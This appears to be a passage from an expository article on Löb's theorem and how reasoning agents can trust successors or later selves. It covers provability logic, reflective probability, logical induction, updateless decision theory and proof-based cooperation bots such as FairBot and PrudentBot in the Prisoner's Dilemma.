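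The theorem prover Milawa replaces its own proof checker if it receives a proof that the old checker's rules could already prove everything the new one accepts. This requires no reflection principle and no large cardinals, but a new checker can never prove anything that the old rules couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar's approach would in principle allow a stronger checker that is still sound.

### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

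All these repairs keep provability as it is. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts instead from the modal logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The usual logic of belief, KD45, has these principles among others:

- the agent believes every theorem of the logic, and believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens,
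- the agent does not believe a contradiction, ¬B⊥,
- if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ, or Bφ → BBφ.

The first and last correspond to the three derivability conditions. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for B. The agent believes ¬B⊥, which is the same as B⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, and the logic is inconsistent. The standard logics of knowledge fail in the same way because they contain the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true.

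Ahrenbach removes Bφ → BBφ, the counterpart of the third condition. He also removes the principle that an agent without a belief believes that it lacks it, since this would bring Bφ → BBφ back. With Kφ for "the agent knows φ", his first logic keeps the axioms that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs are consistent. It adds one restriction on belief:

Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ.

In the first logic, an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. The stronger principle Bφ → BKφ would make the agent believe that all its beliefs are knowledge, and Bφ → BBφ would follow. A second, weaker logic requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know φ.

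Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic, because both allow a model with a single world that has an arrow to itself, and Löb's axiom can fail in that model.

The repair is incomplete, however, because Montague's argument against proving every instance of reflection also applies to K. The argument assumes only that knowledge is true and includes all theorems. It derives a contradiction from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" without using introspection. Ahrenbach's models avoid the problem because they contain no such sentence, but he wants agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. For those agents, the axioms for K would have to be weaker still.

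Even a successful logic of this kind would not help the program at the dam. It may be debatable whether an agent believes that it believes φ, but the third condition is a theorem about proofs, so a successor that acts on proofs satisfies it whatever logic of belief we choose. Ahrenbach presents his logics as models of human-like reasoners, alongside models based on provability.

### Payor's definition of a good successor

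In the chocolate problem, Prover accepts only provable winners and rejects its own copy, because PA would have to prove □Win(Y) → Win(Y) for every Y. Payor changes the property that the program looks for. Let a program X be *good* if

- X accepts chocolate, and
- for every Y that X accepts, PA proves that Y is good.

The definition is circular, but "good" appears on the right-hand side only inside "PA proves", so the diagonal lemma gives a formula Good(X) that satisfies it. Let NewProver be the program that always accepts chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y).

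1. NewProver always accepts chocolate, so PA proves that Good(NewProver) is equivalent to "for every Y that NewProver accepts, □Good(Y)".
2. NewProver accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y), so this becomes "for every Y, □Good(Y) → □Good(Y)".
3. That is a tautology, so PA proves Good(NewProver).
4. NewProver therefore accepts its own copy.

The step that needed reflection, □Win(Y) → Win(Y), now has a box on both sides, so PA only has to prove that later proofs of goodness will exist, not that they are correct.

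If PA is sound, goodness guarantees chocolate. Suppose X is good and accepts Y. Then PA proves Good(Y), so Y is good and accepts chocolate, and the same holds for any program that Y accepts. PA cannot complete this argument itself, so the people who decide to run the program, rather than the program itself, must assume that PA is sound.

NewProver does more than Copier, which only recognises its own code. *Working through a small tiling result* sketches a proof that NewProver accepts every program that Prover accepts. Let E be the sentence "for every X, □Win(X) → □Good(X)", and suppose that PA proves E. If PA proves that X is a winner, it also proves that each Y accepted by X is a winner, provided that PA can verify which programs X accepts. By E, PA proves each such Y good, and this makes X good. So E follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. E also implies that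 Prover is good, so NewProver accepts Prover as a successor, although Prover would reject a copy of itself.

The trick depends on the word "and" in the definition. Suppose we applied it to the button with "or" instead, and called an agent good if it presses the button *or* PA proves that the next agent is good. If PA proves that all the agents are good, then all of them are good, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. Every agent could then wait forever and still be provably good. Payor's definition avoids this because each program must accept chocolate itself, whatever its successors do.

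NewProver still rejects some programs it should accept. Payor's example, called Relay here, always accepts chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □□Good(Y), that is, when PA proves that a proof of Good(Y) exists. If PA is sound, Relay accepts the same programs as NewProver and is just as safe. But to prove Relay good, PA would have to prove □□Good(Y) → □Good(Y) for every Y. When Y is Refuser, the program that answers no to both questions, PA refutes Good(Y), so the implication amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. A sound PA doesn't prove this, so NewProver rejects Relay.

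A commenter on the post objected that equations like the one defining "good" usually have infinitely many solutions, so Payor might have defined a whole family of predicates. An agent using one of them would trust its exact copy but not an agent using another, and so would do no better than Copier. Payor replied that the predicate refers to itself only inside a box, and the commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. Let Good and Good* be two solutions, and suppose PA proves that they agree on every program. Then PA proves Good(Y) exactly when it proves Good*(Y), so the two definitions have the same right-hand side and the predicates agree. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree. Sawin's theorem about circular theories uses the same reasoning.

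Payor calls the fix brittle and specific to the problem. It works because the successor happens to search for a proof where the definition allows an extra box. The difficulty returns if a successor relies on PA's proofs in some other way, as Relay does.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's descending theories | Trust in the next theory for every sentence, with no theory weaker than PA | Soundness. Every theory proves ZFC inconsistent, and the agents can put off the button forever |
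| Fallenstein's descending theories | Soundness and an endless series of successors | Trust in anything beyond Π₁ sentences |
| Parametric polymorphism | One theory for all generations, with true theorems about ordinary arithmetic | Goals that do not count steps, and unconditional use of reported proofs |
| Weaver's assertibility predicate | A proof that all the theory's own theorems are assertible, and the use of reported proofs | The step from "assertible" to "true". Successors that act need constants with no ordinary values |
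| Model polymorphism | One standard of proof for every update, including updates to the replacement mechanism | Independence from large cardinals, since safety for t updates assumes t of them |
| Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics | Consistent beliefs and true knowledge | Belief in one's own beliefs, and unrestricted self-reference about knowledge |
| Payor's good successors | Approval of copies and of many differently written programs | A proof inside PA that later successors accept chocolate, and approval of programs such as Relay |

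## Trust expressed in probabilities

Even NewProver acts only on proofs. A person who works in PA would more naturally say that she is almost certain of Con(PA), and Gödel's theorem does not rule this out. A function P that assigns each sentence a probability is coherent over T if it gives 1 to everything T proves, 0 to everything T refutes, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ. One can picture P as spreading weight over the structures that satisfy T's axioms, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the structures where φ is true. If T is sound, Con(T) is true in some of these structures, so a coherent P can give Con(T) a probability of 99%.

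High credence in reflection also lets the mathematician with the proof checker use some of its reports. Suppose she gives □φ → φ a probability of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is her probability that φ has a proof but is false. If she gave □φ a probability of 0.5 before the checker reported a proof of φ, her probability for φ after the report should be 1 − 0.01/0.5, or 0.98. If she gave □φ only 0.01, the same calculation yields 0, and she would take the report as evidence that T is unsound, just as she would a report that T proves ⊥.

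An agent that judges its own later self also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and this brings self-reference back.

### An assignment that describes itself

We add a symbol p to the language, intended to stand for P. Ideally P would assign probability 1 to every true statement of its own exact values, such as "p(φ) = 0.7" when P(φ) = 0.7. No coherent P can do this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to p(G) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "p(G) < 1", and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "p(G) = 1", which implies that G is false, so P(G) is 0, again a contradiction.

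In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a slight loss of precision removes the contradiction. Their reflection principle requires, for every φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p(φ) < b) = 1.

P can then describe its own values to within any margin, but not exactly. P(G) must still be 1, by the first half of the argument above. But P now assigns probability 1 only to the statements that p(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which together are compatible with p(G) < 1. A liar sentence equivalent to "p(L) < 0.5" gets a probability of exactly 0.5. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

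The proof that such a P exists looks for a fixed point.

1. Take the set of all assignments that are coherent over T in the extended language. The average of two such assignments is coherent, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
2. For each P in the set, let f(P) contain every assignment Q in the set that describes P correctly, meaning that Q(a < p(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. At least one such Q exists. Take a structure that satisfies T, interpret p in it as P, and let Q give 1 to the sentences true there and 0 to the rest.
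3. Suppose that P₁, P₂ and so on converge to P, that each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly, and that the Qₙ converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, the same holds of Pₙ from some point on, so Q describes P correctly. This step needs strict inequalities. With ≤ in place of <, P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly smaller.
4. Under these conditions, a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P). That P describes itself correctly.

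*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges that the argument shows that P should exist but not how to compute it. No program could compute even rough values of P. P assigns 1 to PA's theorems and 0 to the sentences PA refutes, so a program that calculated P to within 1/4 would separate the two groups, which no program can do.

P also cannot believe that it satisfies the principle. Let α be the sentence "p is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". If α holds, p(G) must be 1, because if p(G) were less than 1, p would assign probability 1 to the sentence "p(G) < 1" and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So α implies that G is false. But P(G) = 1, so P(α) = 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* explains that this result ended a plan to give α some small probability and gain reflective power by repeatedly conditioning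 on it. P can be certain of each instance of a slightly blurred version of the principle, but the discussion under the post leaves open whether P can be certain of the general statement.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves a further limit, that P gives no weight to structures whose numbers are the ordinary ones. This is because P assigns probability 1 to the statements that p(G) is less than 1 and that it is greater than 0.9, 0.99 and so on. In every structure that gets weight, p(G) must therefore fall short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, which requires non-standard numbers. The proof assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many cases. If they need to add up only over finitely many cases, an assignment can put all its weight on the ordinary numbers and still satisfy a version of the reflection principle.

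This limit is less serious than it sounds, because a non-standard structure can agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence that doesn't mention p. The existence proof works even when T consists of all true sentences of arithmetic. P then assigns probability 1 to Con(PA) and to every instance of reflection for PA. But no program can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom of this T, and P assigns probability 1 to those sentences only because they are already axioms.

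### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities. Under such a counterpart, a system that proves "if p(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" would also prove φ. This fails when φ is ⊥. A system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 can prove that p(⊥) is below 0.9. It therefore proves "if p(⊥) ≥ 0.9, then ⊥", whose condition is false, but it does not prove ⊥.

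Löb's proof fails for probabilities at the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ, which holds only approximately. If p(φ) is at least 0.951, the system can be nearly certain that p(φ) is at least 0.95, but not that it is at least 0.951. Suppose the system proves "if p(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", and let ψ be the sentence "if p(ψ) ≥ 0.95, then φ". Löb's steps then give "if p(ψ) ≥ 0.951, then φ". To conclude ψ, we would need 0.95 in place of 0.951, and we can make this difference as small as we like but cannot remove it.

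Montague's argument still applies to probabilities, however. It shows that if L is a sentence equivalent to p(L) < 0.9, no consistent system can prove "if p(L) ≥ 0.9, then L", as long as the system can also prove that its theorems have probabilities near 1. As with Rosser's predicate, therefore, Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilities, but a consistent system still cannot prove every instance of reflection.

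Those instances are too strong anyway. If an agent's probabilities are well calibrated, about a tenth of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are false. It is more sensible to require that if an agent learns it will later give φ a probability of 0.9, it should give φ that probability now.

### Logical induction

The assignments so far immediately give probability 1 to every theorem, however long its proof. A real reasoner finds theorems gradually and needs sensible probabilities in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes such a reasoner as a market.

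A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true. Its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), serves as the reasoner's probability for φ that day. A slow process publishes theorems, and by day n it might, for example, have published everything that PA proves in at most n characters. A trader is a program that decides, in time polynomial in n, what to buy and sell on day n. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

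A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. To construct one, Garrabrant and colleagues show how to find prices at which a given trader would not trade. They then combine all the traders into one, adding more each day.

The construction requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price. If the trader's orders must change continuously from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between. For a sequence of sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 50 cents", MIRI reports that the prices come extremely close to 50 cents and fall on either side in a pattern that no efficient program can predict.

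Suppose an efficient program writes down a sentence φₙ for each day n, and every φₙ is a theorem. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proofs appear much later. This result is called provability induction. It holds because a trader could otherwise profit by repeatedly buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. When no such pattern exists, the prices follow frequencies. For example, a claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7 costs about 10 cents until someone can calculate the digit. Levine suggests that an agent could use such prices to decide how confident to be about what an unfamiliar program will do.

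### Consistency up to a bound

Let con(n) be the sentence "PA has no proof of ⊥ with n or fewer symbols". According to Critch's slides *Logical Induction*, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to con(n) on day n tends to 1. This follows from provability induction, because if PA is consistent, it proves each con(n) by calculation. The inductor assigns con(n) a high probability without first completing that calculation.

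The same reasoning covers stronger theories. Let U be any consistent theory with computer-checkable axioms, such as ZFC if it is consistent, and let g be any computable function. For each n, PA can prove by a finite search that U proves no contradiction in g(n) or fewer symbols. A program can write this sentence without calculating g(n), so the sentence's probability tends to 1 as n grows, even if g grows far too fast for anyone to carry out the search.

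For PA itself, the result extends beyond consistency, because PA proves, by a similar search, every sentence of the form "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ". An inductor over PA therefore learns to assign high probabilities to these sentences too, for any efficiently generated sequence of φs and bounds. This is close to what the mathematician wanted from her checker, provided the checker's report includes a limit on the proof's length.

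Gödel's second theorem concerns the general statement Con(PA), and the inductor never becomes certain of it. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The limit cannot be 0, because a trader with $1 could then spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would collect endless shares for a dollar, and the published theorems would never rule out that each is worth $1. A similar argument excludes 1. Critch's slides also show that if PA does not prove φ, the limiting price is at most 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) measures how long a description φ requires.

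The inductor therefore becomes confident of each bounded case in time but never certain that all of them hold, which is the gap Weaver described. These theorems also do not guarantee that the inductor assigns Con(PA) a high probability in the limit. *Logical Induction* notes that no computable method can simultaneously be approximately coherent, keep an open mind about undecided sentences, and become certain of every true general statement as it sees more instances.

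The inductor's confidence in stronger theories is also only confidence in their consistency, and most purposes require soundness. For example, the inductor rightly expects no contradiction from PA + ¬Con(PA) within any bound, although that theory is unsound.

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor would still satisfy the definition if we set every probability it assigns on day 23 to zero. An agent making an irreversible decision that day therefore can't rely on the theorems for that decision.

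### Trust in later prices

Logical inductors satisfy a version of the requirement that an agent adopt now any probability it learns it will have later. Let f(n) be a later day that is easy to calculate from n. In the limit, the price of φₙ on day n equals the inductor's expectation, on day n, of the price on day f(n). If the inductor predictably expected the price to rise, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

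A second theorem concerns trust more directly. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later probability being above q, is at least q in the limit. For example, if the inductor supposes that it will give a conjecture more than 90% after another year of calculation, it gives the conjecture at least about 90% now under that supposition.

The exact statement replaces "above q" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price passes q. A sharp threshold would fail for the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given a later price of at least 50 cents, this sentence is certainly false, so the inductor should not defer to that price. The gradual threshold serves the same purpose as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle and the gap between 0.95 and 0.951 in Armstrong's argument.

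Neither theorem conflicts with Löb's, because the inductor does not prove that its later beliefs are true. It still treats a later price of 0.9 as a 10% risk of error. The proofs of both theorems are carried out outside the inductor and assume that the published theorems are consistent.

### Estimates based on arguments

A heuristic estimator starts from a given set of arguments instead of from prices that improve every day. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines it as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Its main rule is to treat two quantities as independent until an argument gives a reason not to. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes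 up to N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%.

The same method initially predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. The prediction fails once someone points out that one of the two numbers must be even. The probability accounted for coincidences but not for the possibility of a better argument, so even a probability of 1 is a weak reason for trust here.

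Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving expectations that add up and respecting proofs, but they know of no estimator that has all six. None of the six concerns the estimator's view of its own later estimates. The researchers also wanted each further argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, but they don't expect any estimator to do this, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Heuristic estimators therefore have no theorems on self-trust like those for the logical inductor.

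### Trust as not preferring to modify

A successor has beliefs, but it also acts. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, says that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other agent's choices. This definition is relative to a set of possible modifications, and it also applies to one agent at two different times.

An agent that maximises expected utility in the usual way can fail to trust itself. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a loss, and an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to modify its later self so that it pays.

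Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, or UDT, avoids this by judging each action from the agent's point of view before it made any observations. UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, specifying an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems, each with the conclusion that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself.

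The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modifying. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every action and no agent has to trust another. The theorem thus avoids the difficulty of Vingean reflection, in which an agent cannot predict its successor's choices.

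UDT 1.0 fits that situation better but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above 2/3, it prefers red, and it would then gain by modifying itself to press green both times. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

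In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how it decides. Suppose the program at the dam could hard-wire how it will respond to a high water reading tomorrow. The theorem assumes that a self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications.

1. Hard-wiring "open gate 2 at high water" is worth the same as only appearing to do so today and opening gate 2 at high water anyway. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
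2. That is worth no more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary action today and an action at high water tomorrow.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action today combined with "whichever action at high water belongs to the best pair". This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The program is certain that the action described in step 3 is also the best one at high water considered on its own. This is Action Coordination.
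5. The program is certain that it will choose whichever action is best on its own, although it doesn't know which one that is. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.
6. The condition about tomorrow therefore adds nothing, and hard-wiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

This is the result they wanted, an agent that trusts its later choices without knowing them. But step 3 requires the program to value an unnamed best action at least as highly as if it knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to "knowing how good your next move in chess will be" before choosing it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. For these they cite the reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues, but the probability assignment that satisfies this principle is not computable.

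The theorems evaluate every action by the agent's own prior, so an agent can trust its later self completely in this sense even if its beliefs about floods are badly mistaken. Such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, but it may still do so when it is indifferent.

### Obstacles for logical inductors

To make the theorems realistic, one would replace the ideal prior with a logical inductor. An earlier result uses a logical inductor for an agent that chooses between two actions each day by comparing their expected utilities at the inductor's prices. In the limit, the agent expects no gain from handing its choices for the next k days to any efficient rule, for a fixed k.

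The result assumes that the agent gives "whatever I do" the same value as the particular action it takes. This fails in some environments, such as one that simulates the agent, gives 0 for the action it chooses, and would have given 1 for the other. The agent can't predict its own choice, so it values each particular action at about 1/2, but it values "whatever I do" at 0. It would therefore rather let something else choose. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out a similar mismatch.

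The proof also works only for rules whose actions the inductor can calculate in advance, so it doesn't cover a successor that responds to its surroundings or reasons as well as the agent does. It doesn't extend to ever longer periods either. Trust over k days depends on k approximate equalities, each of which becomes accurate at its own rate. If the period grows, new equalities may keep being added before the old ones are accurate enough. For example, an agent might be sure that swimming steadily would get it to a distant island, but stay ashore because it doubts that it would keep swimming the whole way.

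Learning doesn't easily remove these doubts, because an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is usually one of them.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) relies on the agent's original probabilities, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. UDT also has to average over possible observations, and for a reasoner that learns by thinking, an observation is a complete list of its new prices. The inductor won't have priced any sentence describing such a list, because the sentence would be too long. Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes a Bayesian update. His conditions still allow the inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will match today's, so Demski and colleagues consider them incomplete. They conjecture that further conditions would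 yield a tiling theorem.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In a second paper from 2025, Demski gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of assuming that a class of self-modifications always succeeds. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes replacing Faith in Joint Argmax with a version whose error averages out to zero as the agent learns.

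Demski has since given updateless decision theory a lower priority. According to his page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers (*Abram Demski*), he now studies agents that do update. He uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress by AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. The existing self-trust theorems don't answer this, because they relate an inductor only to its own later prices.

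## Cooperation between programs that search for proofs about each other

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to approve a successor, but it can help two agents cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more point whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

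Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. No program can exploit it, that is, defect against it while it cooperates.

CliqueBot has the same weakness as Copier in the chocolate problem, because an extra comment in the code is enough to prevent cooperation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) mentions that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee specified his as a formula, so even the two original CliqueBots would defect against each other. A list of acceptable opponents helps only with programs the author thought of in advance.

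A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and simulating its opponent otherwise. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without starting another, and the process ends.

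### FairBot

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted the chocolate problem as cousin_it, proposed in 2010 that the program look for a proof that its opponent cooperates. FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The diagonal lemma lets the definition refer to FairBot itself. We again assume an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given statement, but two FairBots also cooperate without one if they search all proofs up to a large enough length.

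Suppose two people implement FairBot differently, as FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves the following lines.

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' code.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

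Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Each program needs only some finite proof to exist, and the four lines show that one does. Neither program has to follow the seemingly endless regress in which what FairBot₁ does depends on what FairBot₂ can prove about FairBot₁, and so on.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the code, because both programs would defect if both searches failed. They cooperate because they search for a proof of cooperation, and Löb's theorem makes the outcome they search for come true, even when it is the worse one. For example, a program could defect if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperate. Two of these programs always defect against each other, although their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the same four lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

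The two FairBots don't need to use the same theory. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one searches for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA + ¬Con(PA). These theories contradict each other, so neither program can trust the other's theory. But both theories contain PA, so both prove A ∧ B, and the programs cooperate.

If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will too. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. A FairBot that uses the consistent but unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The theory proves that this program cooperates, but the program actually defects.

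*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 and a program that cooperates gets at most 2.

### Modal agents

Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y". FairBot's definition is then

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

A modal agent is a program described in this way by a formula of GL. The formula may refer to what the opponent does against the agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside a □. The formula for DefectBot, which always defects, is ⊥, and the formula for CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is ⊤. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because modal agents treat two programs alike whenever PA proves that the two always act alike.

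When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique result. No variables remain, so we can calculate the result on a single chain of worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with arrows from each world to all lower-numbered ones. A formula □A is true at world n if A is true at every world below n. We start at world 0, where every □A is true, and work upwards.

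- **FairBot against FairBot.** At world 0, □A and □B are true, so both programs cooperate. At world 1, the boxes are true because both cooperate at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later world.
- **FairBot against DefectBot.** FairBot cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true. This holds at world 0, but from world 1 upwards □⊥ is false, and FairBot defects.

The programs actually do whatever the chain settles on. PA proves any result that holds at every world. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥, which is false only at world 0, so PA+1 proves any result that holds from world 1 upwards. Similarly, PA+n proves any result that holds from world n upwards. All these theories are sound if PA is, so the result that the chain settles on is true.

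Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that computes these matches. According to *A primer on provability logic*, it was fast enough to verify the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues. It also helped them find a better agent than FairBot.

### PrudentBot and the need for PA+1

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues argue against regarding this as a virtue, because many things whose behavior doesn't depend on predictions about us are CooperateBots in this sense. A cold virus, for example, could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does, and nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends.

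PrudentBot cooperates with X if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Since □(¬□⊥ → φ) expresses "PA+1 proves φ", PrudentBot's formula is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

Suppose the opponent is FairBot. FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, so the condition about DefectBot becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is a theorem. That leaves PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), and FairBot's definition gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These are the same two equivalences as for a pair of FairBots, so both programs cooperate.

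When PrudentBot plays against CooperateBot, PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, but the condition about DefectBot becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 upwards, so PrudentBot defects, and proving this requires PA+2.

| PrudentBot's opponent | PA proves that the opponent cooperates | PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot cooperates if and only if | Result |
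|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | no | yes | □⊥ | both defect |
| CooperateBot | yes | no | □□⊥ | only PrudentBot defects |
| FairBot | yes | yes | ⊤ | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | ⊤ | both cooperate |

The condition about DefectBot needs a stronger theory than PA because it concerns a search that fails. PA can prove that another program's search in PA will succeed, but not that it will fail. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so to prove that it has no proof of the opposite, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

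Some proof searches need a stronger system than PA+1. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program, here called DoubleBot, that cooperates with X if PA proves that PA proves that X cooperates with DoubleBot. It resembles Relay, which NewProver rejected in the chocolate problem. If PA is sound, no program can exploit DoubleBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. But DoubleBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ is true, and to refute □□⊥, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against DoubleBot. A version of PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the condition about DefectBot would cooperate with it.

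Arbital's *Modal combat* states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. DoubleBot is a counterexample, because FairBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets only 1.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program must test its opponent against some third program, such as DefectBot, if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that X considers only how its opponent acts against X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so X must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

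### Why no program is best against every opponent

For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program can do best against everyone. Barasz and colleagues found three difficulties even when the opponents are restricted to modal agents, which respond only to behaviour.

Modal agents can still reward strange behaviour. If two modal agents do not always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so a program has to let DefectBot exploit it to get TrollBot's cooperation.

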